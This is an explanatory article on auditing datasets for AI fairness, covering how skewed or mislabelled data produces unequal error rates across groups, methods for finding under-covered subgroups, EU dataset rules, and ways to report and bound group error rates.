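# How to tell whether a dataset limits an AI system's fairness, and which groups its errors harm most

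## How the makeup of a dataset leads to unequal error rates

Many AI systems sort people or cases into categories, such as chest X-rays that do or don't show pneumonia, or loan applicants who are likely or unlikely to repay. Developers build these systems from past examples and usually judge them by the overall error rate, the share of cases they get wrong. A system can have a low overall error rate and still fail one part of the population several times as often as the rest. Researchers call this disparate performance, and *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), a review of how companies and outsiders test AI, traces it to sparse data, skewed datasets and modelling decisions. Sparse and skewed data determine much of what a system can learn before anyone chooses a model.

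A system learns from examples called its training data. Each example pairs features, such as the pixels of an X-ray or the lines of a credit history, with a label that records the outcome the system should predict. Developers keep other examples out of training as test data and compare the system's predictions with those examples' labels. A group is any set of people who share one or more attributes, which need not be demographic. The patients of one clinic form a group, as do people photographed with the same type of camera. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the outcome is true. If 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have a disease, its base rate is 10%.

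### Counting errors by kind

Suppose a system flags 170 of those 1,000 patients as ill. Comparing the flags with the true outcomes gives four counts, which form the confusion matrix.

| | System flags | System does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Patient is ill | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives |
| Patient is healthy | 90 false positives | 810 true negatives |

The false negative rate is the share of ill patients whom the system misses, here 20 / (20 + 80) = 20%. The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom it flags, here 90 / (90 + 810) = 10%. The positive predictive value, also called precision, is the share of flagged patients who are ill, here 80 / (80 + 90) = 47%. The overall error rate, 110 in 1,000 or 11%, counts a missed illness and a false alarm equally, although patients seldom consider them equivalent.

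Positive predictive value changes with the base rate because its denominator includes both ill and healthy people. Suppose that at a second clinic 500 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the system still misses 20% of the ill and flags 10% of the healthy. It now flags 400 ill patients and 50 healthy ones, so its positive predictive value rises to 89% even though it is no better at reading scans.

Published audits can mislead on this point. *Predictive Representativity* (2025) covers several skin-cancer classifiers trained only on HAM10000, a public collection of skin-lesion images. One of them had a precision of 0.897 on lighter skin and 0.484 on darker skin, nearly the same figures as for the two invented clinics. Yet most of the models caught only a slightly smaller share of cancers on darker skin. Skin cancer is rarer in darker-skinned populations, and if the test images follow that pattern,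 much of the precision gap may come from the difference in base rates.

Three common definitions of fairness use these quantities, and *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives the formal versions. A risk score is calibrated when its values match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the people who score 0.3 turn out to have the outcome. A system satisfies demographic parity when it flags the same share of every group, and equalised odds when its false positive rate and its false negative rate are each the same in every group. When base rates differ, calibration within each group and equalised odds generally cannot both hold, and even the best possible predictor will usually have different error rates in different groups. A gap in error rates can therefore remain even after every fault in the data has been fixed.

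An overall error rate is the average of the groups' error rates, weighted by each group's share of the population (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021, *Representation Matters*). Suppose a test set has 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, and the system errs on 5% of A and 25% of B. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%, which does not show that the error rate for B is five times the rate for A.

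Much the same arithmetic applies during training, because standard learning methods adjust a model to reduce its average loss, a measure of error, over the training examples. If there are nine examples from group A for every one from group B, cutting A's error by one percentage point lowers the average error by 0.9 points, while the same cut for B lowers it by 0.1. Training therefore favours A when a model cannot fit both groups equally well.

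### Five routes from data to unequal errors

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, consider "biased data", an explanation often given for such gaps, too broad to help anyone find a remedy. They imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects pictures of women until the numbers are even, and the detector improves on women. A colleague's model predicts which job candidates are suitable, and it rarely picks women. He also adds many more women to his data, but nothing changes. His labels are ratings from human assessors, which are a poor measure of actual qualification, and the new examples have the same kind of rating. These are two of five ways that data can produce unequal errors, and several can occur in one dataset.

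The smile detector had too few examples of a group. A model's estimates are unstable for kinds of cases on which it has little data. Even a perfectly representative dataset can have this problem, as Suresh and Guttag point out, because a group that makes up 5% of the population will make up about 5% of the dataset, which may be too little to learn from. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of imbalance using 112,120 chest X-rays labeled for 14 conditions. They trained the same model on sets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the patients were female. Every split was the same size, and the male and female portions had equal numbers of cases of each disease, so that only the sex mix varied. The team repeated the experiment on 20 random splits and tested men and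 women separately.

Even when the minority sex made up 25% of the training set, the model did significantly worse on that sex than a model trained on a balanced set. The balanced model did about as well on each sex as a model trained only on that sex, so the experiment detected no loss in performance for men when women made up half of the training set.

Dermatology systems learn mostly from images of light skin and mostly from images of cancers, so when one fails on a dark-skinned patient with eczema, either shortage could be responsible. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate the two. Moving a model trained on cancer images to a collection dominated by other skin conditions cut its balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the categories) from 0.62 to 0.21. On a second collection, with diagnoses broadly similar across skin tones, the gap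 between the best and worst tone group was 0.14, and the lightest group fared worst. The second figure is uncertain because it rests on 55 to 77 test images per tone group, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.28, and the two tasks had different numbers of categories. Still, the results suggest that the group short of data need not be a demographic one, since here it seems to have been people with conditions other than cancer.

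More data does not help much when the link between features and outcome differs from group to group. Suresh and Guttag give the example of HbA1c, a blood measure used to diagnose and monitor diabetes. Its levels differ in complex ways across ethnicities and between the sexes, so the same reading can have different implications for different patients. Suppose a certain reading precedes complications in 20% of group A and 40% of group B, nine in ten people with that reading belong to A, and the model has no information that distinguishes the groups. Its best single estimate of the risk is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 40% = 22%, which is nearly right for A but little more than half the true risk for B. Balancing the data between the groups moves the estimate to 30%, which is 10 percentage points too high for A and 10 too low for B.

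The condition about nothing giving the group away does real work in that example. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, express it as a formula:

p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) · p(a | x)

Here x stands for the features, y for the outcome and a for the group. If the features reveal the group, p(a | x) is close to 1 for the true group and close to 0 for the others, and a flexible model can learn a separate relationship between x and y for each group. If the features do not reveal the group, the model applies the same blend of the groups' relationships to everyone.

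Features can also carry less information about one group than another. In 2024, Rai and colleagues trained models to predict depression from people's Facebook posts. *Large language models for depression prediction* (Wang, 2024), a letter that raised questions about the study, reproduced the results. With one set of language features, a model trained on White users' posts gave predictions that correlated with depression at 0.392 among White users and 0.132 among Black users. A model trained on Black users' posts did no better for Black users, with a correlation of 0.126, compared with 0.204 among White users. *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?* (De Freitas, 2024) suggests that this may be because social media is public, and people who expect prejudice have reason to keep signs of mental illness for private conversation. If that is right, the posts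 contain little that a model could use to predict depression, and collecting more of them would not solve the problem.

The same research also shows how these routes can overlap. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* reports that use of the word "I" was associated with depression in White users but not in Black users, so the link between word use and depression differed by group. Measuring instruments can cause similar problems. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* gives the example of pulse oximeters, clips that estimate blood oxygen through the skin, whose accuracy varies with skin characteristics. A model that uses their readings as input has less accurate information about some patients.

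Labels that are wrong more often for one group, as in the job-candidate model, also occur in medicine, where they are less obvious. Developers of clinical models often give a negative label to any patient who never had the relevant test. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, compared testing rates for Black and White patients matched by age, sex, complaint and triage score in the emergency departments of two American teaching hospitals. At the Boston hospital, White patients had a blood culture in 10.3% of visits and Black patients in 9.5%. For a complete blood count, the rates were 63.0% for White patients and 61.3% for Black patients. Troponin tests, which detect heart damage, were more common for Black patients, at 19.3% compared with 17.2% for White patients.

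These differences are small, and Chang and colleagues could not measure their effect on any model, because nobody knows the true diagnoses of untested patients. The mechanism is still worrying for an auditor. If doctors miss more infections in one group because they didn't test for them, those patients are recorded as healthy in both the training and evaluation data. A model that labels them healthy is then scored as correct, so the measured false negative rate for that group is too low.

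Wrong labels for one group tend to harm that group more when a model can easily tell the groups apart. Jones and Glocker tested eleven combinations of a medical image dataset and an attribute such as age or sex. In each training set, they switched a random 25% of one group's positive labels to negative, then compared the resulting models on clean test data with models trained on the correct labels. They also measured how well a classifier could identify the group from the image alone, using the AUC, the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). For sex, the AUC ranged from 0.642 on photographs of the retina to 0.986 on one set of chest X-rays. Below 0.9, the false labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy, because the model had to use one rule for everybody and the other group's correct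 labels mostly made up for the false ones. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group tended to lose more accuracy as the groups became easier to tell apart, while the other group was largely unharmed.

Finally, selection determines who enters the data. It can leave a group underrepresented, as when records are gathered through a smartphone app and include few older and poorer people, who are less likely to own a smartphone. A group can also have many records in a dataset that don't represent it well. Jones and Glocker describe patients in different places who reach an ultrasound scanner at different stages of a disease because referral policies differ. If the training data from one district includes only advanced disease, a model cannot learn what early disease looks like there and may well miss it. *Artificial intelligence bias in the prediction and detection of cardiovascular disease* raises a similar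 concern about screening tools that are trained on data from people with optimal access to healthcare but meant for populations where access varies.

An error rate alone is not enough to identify what caused it, so *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits each group's error into noise, bias and variance.

### When the test data lacks the group

All five routes make a system worse for some people. Separately, a test set with few people from one group can hide a system's high error rate on that group. The system in the earlier example errs on 5% of group A and 25% of group B. If a developer tests it on 990 people from A and 10 from B, the overall error rate drops from 7% to 5.2%, although the system has not changed. Even if the developer breaks the results down by group, they have only ten people from which to estimate the error rate for B. Test data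 often comes from the same source as training data, so the group a model has learned least about is often also the group for which its error rate is hardest to measure.

The best-known demonstration is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested commercial software that labels a face as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru found that two existing benchmarks consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, and that darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of one, IJB-A, and 7.4% of the other, Adience. They assembled a more balanced set of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and used it to test classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. The overall error rates were 6.3%, 12.1% and 10.0% respectively, but the rates for darker-skinned women ran from 20.8% to 34.7%, while those for lighter-skinned men never exceeded 0.8%. If the same group rates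 had held on a benchmark with IJB-A's mix of people, the overall error would have been about 2.2% for Microsoft and 5.1% for IBM, less than half of what the balanced set showed. Differences in photo quality between countries did not fully account for the pattern, which also appeared among the South African members alone. Buolamwini and Gebru did not test the training data, which the vendors had not disclosed, so a shortage of darker-skinned women there remained a plausible conjecture. *Evaluation of targeted dataset collection on racial equity in face recognition* (Hong, Kohno and Morgenstern, 2023) recounts that the companies later released updated systems with much lower error rates for darker-skinned people, and credited the improvement to new data collected with skin tone, gender and age in mind. That fits the conjecture, but it is the vendors' own explanation and not a controlled comparison.

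## Choosing groups and checking how well a dataset covers them

To check whether a dataset leaves people out, an auditor has to decide which groups to count, and most researchers choose from a short list. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviews 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI from 2020 to 2024. Of these, 67% grouped people by sex, 64% by race or ethnicity and 36% by age. Only 14% used a clinical attribute, such as a disease or body mass index, and 5% used a property of the scanner or the hospital. None looked at disability, although many countries' laws protect disabled people.

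### Deciding which groups to examine

The characteristics that discrimination law protects are the obvious place to start, but they vary by country. American categories, for example, leave out caste, which can matter a great deal in South Asia. Legal categories also miss people for whom a system is likely to work badly for reasons specific to its task.

Clinicians, patients and developers can often name the groups that a tool might harm most. Mahamadou and colleagues interviewed all three about predictive tools at Stanford's hospitals and asked, among other things, about such groups. The interviewees named eleven. One tool predicts whether a patient's next laboratory test will come back stable, so that doctors can skip it. A doctor worried about patients who restart blood thinners after a bleed, because they need days of monitoring even when their results look steady. Another mentioned dialysis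 patients, whose results fluctuate, and could think of no racial group that the tool would treat unfairly. For a tool that looks for thickened heart muscle in electrocardiograms, a developer named young Black athletes, whose healthy hearts can produce traces that would suggest disease in someone of northern European descent. Patients with limited English came up for a tool that predicts readmission, since they may misunderstand their discharge instructions. None of the 73 studies had examined them.

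There is a reason to expect failure for each of these groups, so they are better candidates than groups an auditor picks just because the dataset has a column for them. However, the interviews covered only one health system, and Mahamadou and colleagues did not measure the tools' error rates for these groups.

An auditor should also consider conditions of use, such as the site, the device or the quality of an image. Mahamadou and colleagues cite an evaluation of a breast-screening system that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared. The system performed about equally well across race, ethnicity and age, but worse on some groups of patients defined by features of the image or the disease, so a purely demographic audit would have missed the problem.

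Developers find it hard to choose which groups to check. In a 2019 study by Holstein and colleagues, which Mahamadou and colleagues quote, a technical director said that the group that matters for essay-grading software may be non-native speakers. An engineer working on image classification asked, "How do you know the unknowns that you're being unfair towards?" The engineer expected to find out only when somebody complained online after release.

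Coarse categories can hide a group even after an auditor has named it. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) describes health datasets that merge small groups into "other" or "mixed", or drop patients who do not fit a two-gender coding. Suppose a dataset has 600 patients under "Asian", of whom 585 have Chinese ancestry and 15 Bangladeshi. The total hides the fact that the dataset contains almost no information about Bangladeshi patients. Racial categories also vary between studies. Mahamadou and colleagues cite a review that found 14 schemes in 60 papers on algorithmic fairness, none of which matched the American census. They also cite a study in which small changes of definition could double the measured disparity. It is safest to ask for the categories as people originally gave them and to merge them only when reporting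 results.

### Comparing the groups in the data

Suppose a hospital group wants a system that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays and has 10,000 labelled images. An auditor might draw up this table for two age groups (the figures are invented).

| | Under 65 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the dataset | 8,000 (80%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Share of the local census | 82% | 18% |
| Share of patients the hospitals X-ray | 55% | 45% |
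| Images with the label "pneumonia" | 800 (10%) | 40 (2%) |
| Images with no record of smoking history | 5% | 30% |
| Negative labels that come from a radiologist | 90% | 40% |

The right comparison for a dataset is with the people the system will be used on, and an auditor can often estimate who they are from appointment or admission records. Older people are slightly over-represented here compared with the census, but they make up 45% of the hospital patients the system will serve, more than twice their share of the dataset. The same applies to places and devices. Mahamadou and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis which found that the data behind American clinical algorithms came largely from California, Massachusetts and New York. A model built on such data may be used on quite different patients in a rural hospital elsewhere.

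Next, the auditor counts how many examples of each label the dataset has for each group. The dataset has 2,000 images of older patients, but only 40 show pneumonia, so a model has only those 40 from which to learn what the disease looks like in older patients. If the developer keeps a quarter of them for testing, the false negative rate is measured on ten images, and each missed case raises it by ten percentage points. Labels are also worth counting for each condition of use. If nearly all the images from a portable scanner show ill patients, a model can score well by recognising the scanner.

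A pneumonia rate of 2% among older patients, against 10% among younger ones, is also suspicious, since pneumonia is generally more common in old age. The last two rows show that the older patients' records have more gaps and weaker labels, which may explain the low rate. Alderman and colleagues note that data from underserved groups is more likely to be incomplete or inaccurate. Of the older patients' 1,960 negative labels, 1,176 (60%) do not come from a radiologist. Perhaps the hospital's software enters "no pneumonia" whenever nobody has reported any. If 5% of those 1,176 patients had pneumonia, the dataset would be missing about 59 cases, more than the 40 it records.

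For this reason, an auditor should list where each label comes from and compare the sources by group. Even when the source is the same for everyone, it can measure different things in different groups. Alderman and colleagues describe an algorithm that allocated extra care in the United States. Its developers used past healthcare costs as the label for medical need. Hospitals had historically spent too little on Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were.

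No table can include people who never entered the data, so the auditor has to write down who they might be. One way is to follow a person's path into the dataset and ask at each step who drops out. In the X-ray example, a patient has to seek care, get a referral, attend a hospital that stores its images digitally and have a record that isn't removed during data cleaning. Alderman and colleagues give examples of losses at several of these points, including people who face barriers to health services and whole regions that lack the money or infrastructure to maintain a dataset.

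### Searching for combinations with too few examples

A dataset can contain many women and many people over 65 but hardly any women over 65. The number of combinations soon becomes too large to check by hand. With 13 yes-or-no attributes, there are 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, because each attribute can be yes, no or left open.

*Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) presents a search for combinations of attribute values that too few records share. Each combination is called a pattern, which fixes the values of some attributes and marks any others X, meaning any value. A pattern's coverage is the number of records that match it, and the pattern is uncovered if that number is below k, a threshold the auditor chooses. Every more specific version of an uncovered pattern is also uncovered, so the search returns only the most general uncovered patterns,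 which become covered if any one of their fixed values is replaced with X.

In this example, a dataset records three attributes in this order: whether the patient is 65 or over, whether the patient is female and whether the clinic is rural, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its five records are 010, 001, 000, 011 and 001. With k set to 1, a gap is a pattern that matches no records. There are 3³ = 27 patterns. The search starts with the most general, XXX, which matches all five records, and then tries those with one fixed value.

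| Pattern | Meaning | Matching records |
|---|---|---|
| 0XX | Under 65 | 5 |
| 1XX | 65 or over | 0 |
| X0X | Male | 3 |
| X1X | Female | 2 |
| XX0 | Urban clinic | 2 |
| XX1 | Rural clinic | 3 |

Since 1XX has no matches, the search can skip the eight more specific patterns that begin with 1, such as 11X (women of 65 or over). The other twelve patterns with two or three fixed values each match at least one record, so the search returns only 1XX, which means the dataset has no patients of 65 or over.

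The answer depends heavily on k. With k = 2, the list grows to four patterns: 1XX, X00 (men at urban clinics), X10 (women at urban clinics) and X11 (women at rural clinics). Filling each gap separately would take five new records, but the three records 100, 110 and 111 are enough because each counts towards two patterns. Asudeh and colleagues also give a method for choosing such records in large datasets, where finding the smallest set is computationally hard.

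Searching from general patterns to specific ones is slow when most patterns are covered, because the search must pass through all of them before it reaches a gap, while searching from specific to general is slow when most are uncovered. The third algorithm in the paper moves towards more specific patterns until it finds an uncovered one, then moves back to the most general version that is still uncovered. It can then skip every pattern that is more general or more specific than that one. No method can be fast on every dataset, since the number of gaps can grow exponentially with the number of attributes.

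On real data, the list of gaps is often long. In a sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes and k = 50, Asudeh and colleagues found several thousand gaps, but only one was defined by a single attribute value and fewer than 40 by two. An auditor can start with those few, which usually describe the largest groups, and ask someone who knows the field to remove combinations that hardly exist, such as teenagers with graduate degrees. For k, Asudeh and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of about 30 and advice from survey research to have 20 to 50 people in each minor subgroup, but neither figure comes from a theory of how much data a model needs.

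They also searched the records of 6,889 people whom American courts had scored with COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. They used sex, age, race and marital status, with a low threshold of k = 10. No single attribute had a gap, but 65 combinations did, and 19 of those fixed only two values. For instance, the dataset had just two widowed Hispanic people, and both had reoffended. A model that relied on those two records would predict that every widowed Hispanic person will reoffend.

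### Measuring how far a dataset is from a population

Coverage search needs only one dataset. If the auditor also has a sample of the population that the system will serve, a distance between the two can summarise how far their makeup differs. The usual distances require very large samples once there are many attributes. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, propose one that needs far fewer. It is the largest difference, over all groups S that one or more attributes define, between the group's shares of the two populations μ and ν:

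MSD(μ, ν) = max over S of |μ(S) − ν(S)|

Suppose younger women, older women, younger men and older men each make up 25% of the population. In the dataset, younger women and older men each make up 40%, while older women and younger men each make up 10%. Both the dataset and the population are half women and half older people, so comparing one attribute at a time shows no difference. The maximum subgroup discrepancy is 0.15, because each group's share of the dataset differs from its share of the population by 15 percentage points.

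Total variation, a standard alternative, is half the sum of the absolute differences over all full combinations of attributes, here 0.30. But its estimate adds up the random error in every combination. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are about a million full combinations. Suppose all are equally common and two samples of 10,000 people are drawn from the same population. The true distance is zero, but few people in one sample will have an exact match in the other, so the estimated total variation will be about 0.99. The maximum subgroup discrepancy of the same samples will be only around 0.02, because it compares the shares of whole groups, such as all women, and a sample of 10,000 is large enough to estimate each share well.

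Wasserstein distances have a similar problem. They measure the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability between points. With many attributes, even two samples from the same population have few points close together, so the estimated effort stays too high unless the samples are very large. In the worst case, the sample size needed to estimate either total variation or the Wasserstein-2 distance grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

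For the maximum subgroup discrepancy the number grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. The search covers at most 3ᵈ groups when there are d yes-or-no attributes, and the error in the largest of many estimated differences depends on the logarithm of how many there are. Němeček and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

true MSD ≤ measured MSD + 4 √((2d + ln(2/δ)) / 2N)

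where N is the size of the smaller sample. With ten attributes and a probability of 95%, the margin is 0.14 for 10,000 people and 0.044 for 100,000. An attribute with six values counts as six yes-or-no attributes here, so d can be larger than it looks.

The bound is conservative. Němeček and colleagues tested the maximum subgroup discrepancy on ten comparisons drawn from US census data, such as residents of Hawaii against residents of Maine. As they increased the sample size, its estimates settled quickly, while estimates of total variation and the Wasserstein distances kept changing. The maximum mean discrepancy did about as well, but it does not identify the group with the largest difference. Finding that group is still computationally hard, although their solver nearly always finished within ten minutes. An open toolkit, *humancompatible.detect* (2025), includes the method.

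The measure gives little weight to small groups. If a group that makes up 1% of the population is absent from the dataset, the difference is only 0.01, and any group whose share is off by two percentage points will rank above it. Coverage search is better suited to finding missing small groups.

### What dataset documentation can show

Much of the information these checks require is known only to the people who built the dataset. They can record it in a datasheet, which covers why and how they collected the data, what it contains, how they labelled and cleaned it, and which uses it suits. Alderman and colleagues present a more specific standard for health data, the STANDING Together recommendations. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, and 194 took part in rounds of voting on which items to keep. According to HTN's *Research study involving 350 experts from 58 countries offers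 recommendations* (2025), 18 of the 29 recommendations concern documentation, including a plain-language summary. The other 11 are for people who use the datasets to build or test AI systems.

Good documentation can reveal problems that aren't visible in the finished data, such as a hospital entering untested patients as healthy or a curator merging five ethnic groups into one. It helps less when nobody collected the information. Alderman and colleagues report that health datasets often record demographic attributes so poorly that no one can work out how well they represent each group. They ask readers to treat missing documentation as a limitation of the dataset, and they intend their recommendations to prompt questions rather than serve as a checklist.

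### Whose text language models learn from

Developers train language models mostly on text from the web, which rarely comes with a record of who wrote it, so researchers have to infer this. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to search 12 public corpora for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. It made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in most of the corpora. The share was lowest, at 0.0009%, in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages.

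These figures are rough. Three native speakers checked a sample of the texts that the classifier had picked out from one corpus, C4. They found features of the language in 45% of the texts with the lowest confidence scores but only 23% of those with the highest. Many of the remaining texts were lists of search terms and artists' names. The true share may therefore be even smaller, unless the classifier also missed many documents.

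Filtering can reduce how well a dataset covers a group. The developers of C4 deleted every page that contained a word from a block list. Counts in *Data Caricatures* for the corpus with and without this step imply that it removed 37% of the documents classified as African American Language but less than 8% of all documents. The classifier will have mislabelled some of those 37%, but Deas and colleagues used a separate tool and found that every grammatical feature of the language they measured became rarer after filtering. They also tested 16 automated filters and found that most were more likely to keep the English associated with white Americans than African American Language.

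Developers usually build quality filters by training a classifier on text they consider good, such as Wikipedia, and keeping the web pages that resemble it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that such filters tend to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested filters of this kind and found that most toxic text passed through them.

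Filters that do target abuse or sexual content can also affect groups differently. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four such filters on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The list of sexual terms used for C4 flagged 77% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It also flagged 61% of sentences that mentioned women and 47% of those that mentioned men. A list of slurs flagged mentions of transgender people less often than mentions of cisgender people (3.5% compared with 5.7%).

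These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so they do not show what share of all mentions of a group the filters would remove. They also show little about whose writing is lost, because a sentence that mentions women may have a male author. In a sample of 500 sentences, two annotators would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, but Stranisci and colleagues had deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

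### What European law requires of datasets

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these checks into legal duties for high-risk systems. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires that, for the system's intended purpose, training, validation and test data be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people or groups the system will be used on, and take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting. In the X-ray example, comparing the data with the hospitals' own patients is therefore closer to the legal test than comparing it with the census. A combination of datasets can meet the standard even if no single dataset does.

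Providers must also manage how they collect, label and clean data, and state what they assume it measures. They must examine it for biases that could lead to discrimination or endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and identify gaps and ways to fill them. If a system involves no training, these rules apply only to its test data. Article 10 sets no minimum number of examples and does not list groups to check, and Němeček and colleagues point out that the Act does not suggest any particular measure of bias. A separate article allows providers to process sensitive personal data for bias checks under strict conditions.

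None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Article 10 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometrics and the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

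### Why a low count does not prove a failure

A model may do badly on a group with few examples, but how badly also depends on how much the group resembles everyone else. Asudeh and colleagues trained a model on the COMPAS records to predict who had reoffended, leaving out one group at a time. Its overall accuracy was 76%. With no Hispanic women in the training data, it was right about fewer than half of the 20 Hispanic women in the test. Accuracy was 39% on women in the "other races" category when they were left out, and 59% on men in the same category when they were left out. All three groups had no training examples when they were tested. Asudeh and colleagues suggest the men did better because their behaviour was more like that of the people still in the data, a similarity that counting each group's examples would not reveal. The tests were small, so the exact figures are uncertain.

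Having many examples from a group doesn't guarantee that a system will work well for that group, because the labels may be flawed, as in Suresh and Guttag's hiring example. To find out whether a system fails a group, an auditor has to run it on members of that group and count the errors.

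## Measuring error rates for groups named in advance

An auditor first has to decide which errors matter. A system that screens benefit claims for fraud can flag an honest claimant, who may lose payments during the investigation, or miss a dishonest one. False positives harm claimants, so the audit should compare false positive rates between groups. In cancer diagnosis, a missed case is usually worse than a false alarm, so the audit should compare false negative rates first. If a flag brings something people want, such as extra nursing care, the people harmed are those who needed it but weren't flagged.

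Sometimes the error harms someone other than the person whose data went into the system. When police search a database for the face of an unknown suspect, a false match puts suspicion on someone whose old photograph is in it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States by March 2026. It also describes the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's use of face recognition to spot alleged shoplifters. Staff confronted customers because of false matches and searched an 11-year-old girl. Regulators noted higher false positive rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities, and banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

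Auditors should write down who each kind of error affects, and what happens to those people next, before seeing any results. Otherwise they may be tempted to report whichever error rate looks best. They also need to know the threshold, the score above which the system flags a case. Lowering it turns some false negatives into true positives and some true negatives into false positives, often by different amounts in different groups. An audit should therefore cover the threshold in use and any others the operator might switch to.

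### Four ways to state the same gap

Suppose two fraud-screening systems each process claims from 9,000 honest people in group A and 1,000 honest people in group B (the figures are invented).

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, group A | 1% | 20% |
| False positive rate, group B | 4% | 30% |
| Difference | 3 points | 10 points |
| Ratio | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Group B's share of all wrongful flags | 31% | 14% |
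| Rate of not being flagged, B divided by A | 0.97 | 0.88 |

System 1 is worse by the ratio and by group B's share of wrongful flags, while System 2 is worse by the difference and by the figure in the last row. The difference is the easiest measure to convert into a number of people. If group B had group A's rate, System 1 would wrongly flag 30 fewer people in group B, and System 2 would flag 100 fewer.

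Ratios between error rates can be very large when the error is rare in the comparison group. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, cites a leading program whose false positive rate was 358 times higher among West African women over 65 than among Eastern European men between 35 and 50. A reader cannot tell from that ratio whether the error affects one woman in ten or one in a million.

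A group's share of wrongful flags means little without a comparison. In 2025, 24% of the people whose faces South Wales Police officers chose to check by smartphone were from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Ethnic minorities make up about 7% of the local population and 11% of people arrested there. They were 4.2 times as likely as everyone else to be scanned relative to population, and 2.6 times as likely relative to arrests, although arrests also depend on whom the police choose to stop. For wrongful flags, the natural comparison is with the people the system could wrongly flag. In the example, these are the honest claimants, and group B has 10% of them but 31% of System 1's wrongful flags.

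The last row of the table applies the four-fifths rule, which American agencies adopted for employment in 1978. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the most-selected group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. An employer who hires 10% of applicants from A and 7% from B has a ratio of 0.70 and fails, even though its rejection rates of 90% and 93% are almost equal. Because the rule compares rates of the favourable outcome, a screening tool that flags few people will nearly always pass. System 1 passes easily even though honest people in B are four times as likely to face an investigation. Strictly, the rule covers all claimants, not only honest ones, but this hardly changes the result if fraud is rare. The rule is also closer to demographic parity than to a comparison of errors, because it ignores whether each person deserved the outcome.

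The rule belongs to the American law of disparate impact, which covers practices that are neutral on paper but burden one group more than others. An executive order of April 2025 made enforcing that law a low priority for federal agencies, and in December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. Workers and job applicants can still sue, because an executive order cannot repeal the statute that covers employment.

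No single measure is enough, but readers can calculate any of the four if an audit publishes the error counts and the size of each group.

### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose a system wrongly flags 6 of the 60 honest people from one group in a test. The measured false positive rate is 10%, but another 60 people from the same group might have produced 3 errors or 10. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible true rates. Auditors calculate it with a method that, over many repeated samples, would capture the true rate about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval works reasonably well for small groups:

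(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured error rate, n is the number of people and z is 1.96. For 6 errors among 60 people, the Wilson interval runs from 4.7% to 20.1%, while the textbook formula, p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 2.4% to 17.6%. The textbook formula fails when there are no errors, because it always gives 0% to 0%. With no errors among 60 people, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 6%.

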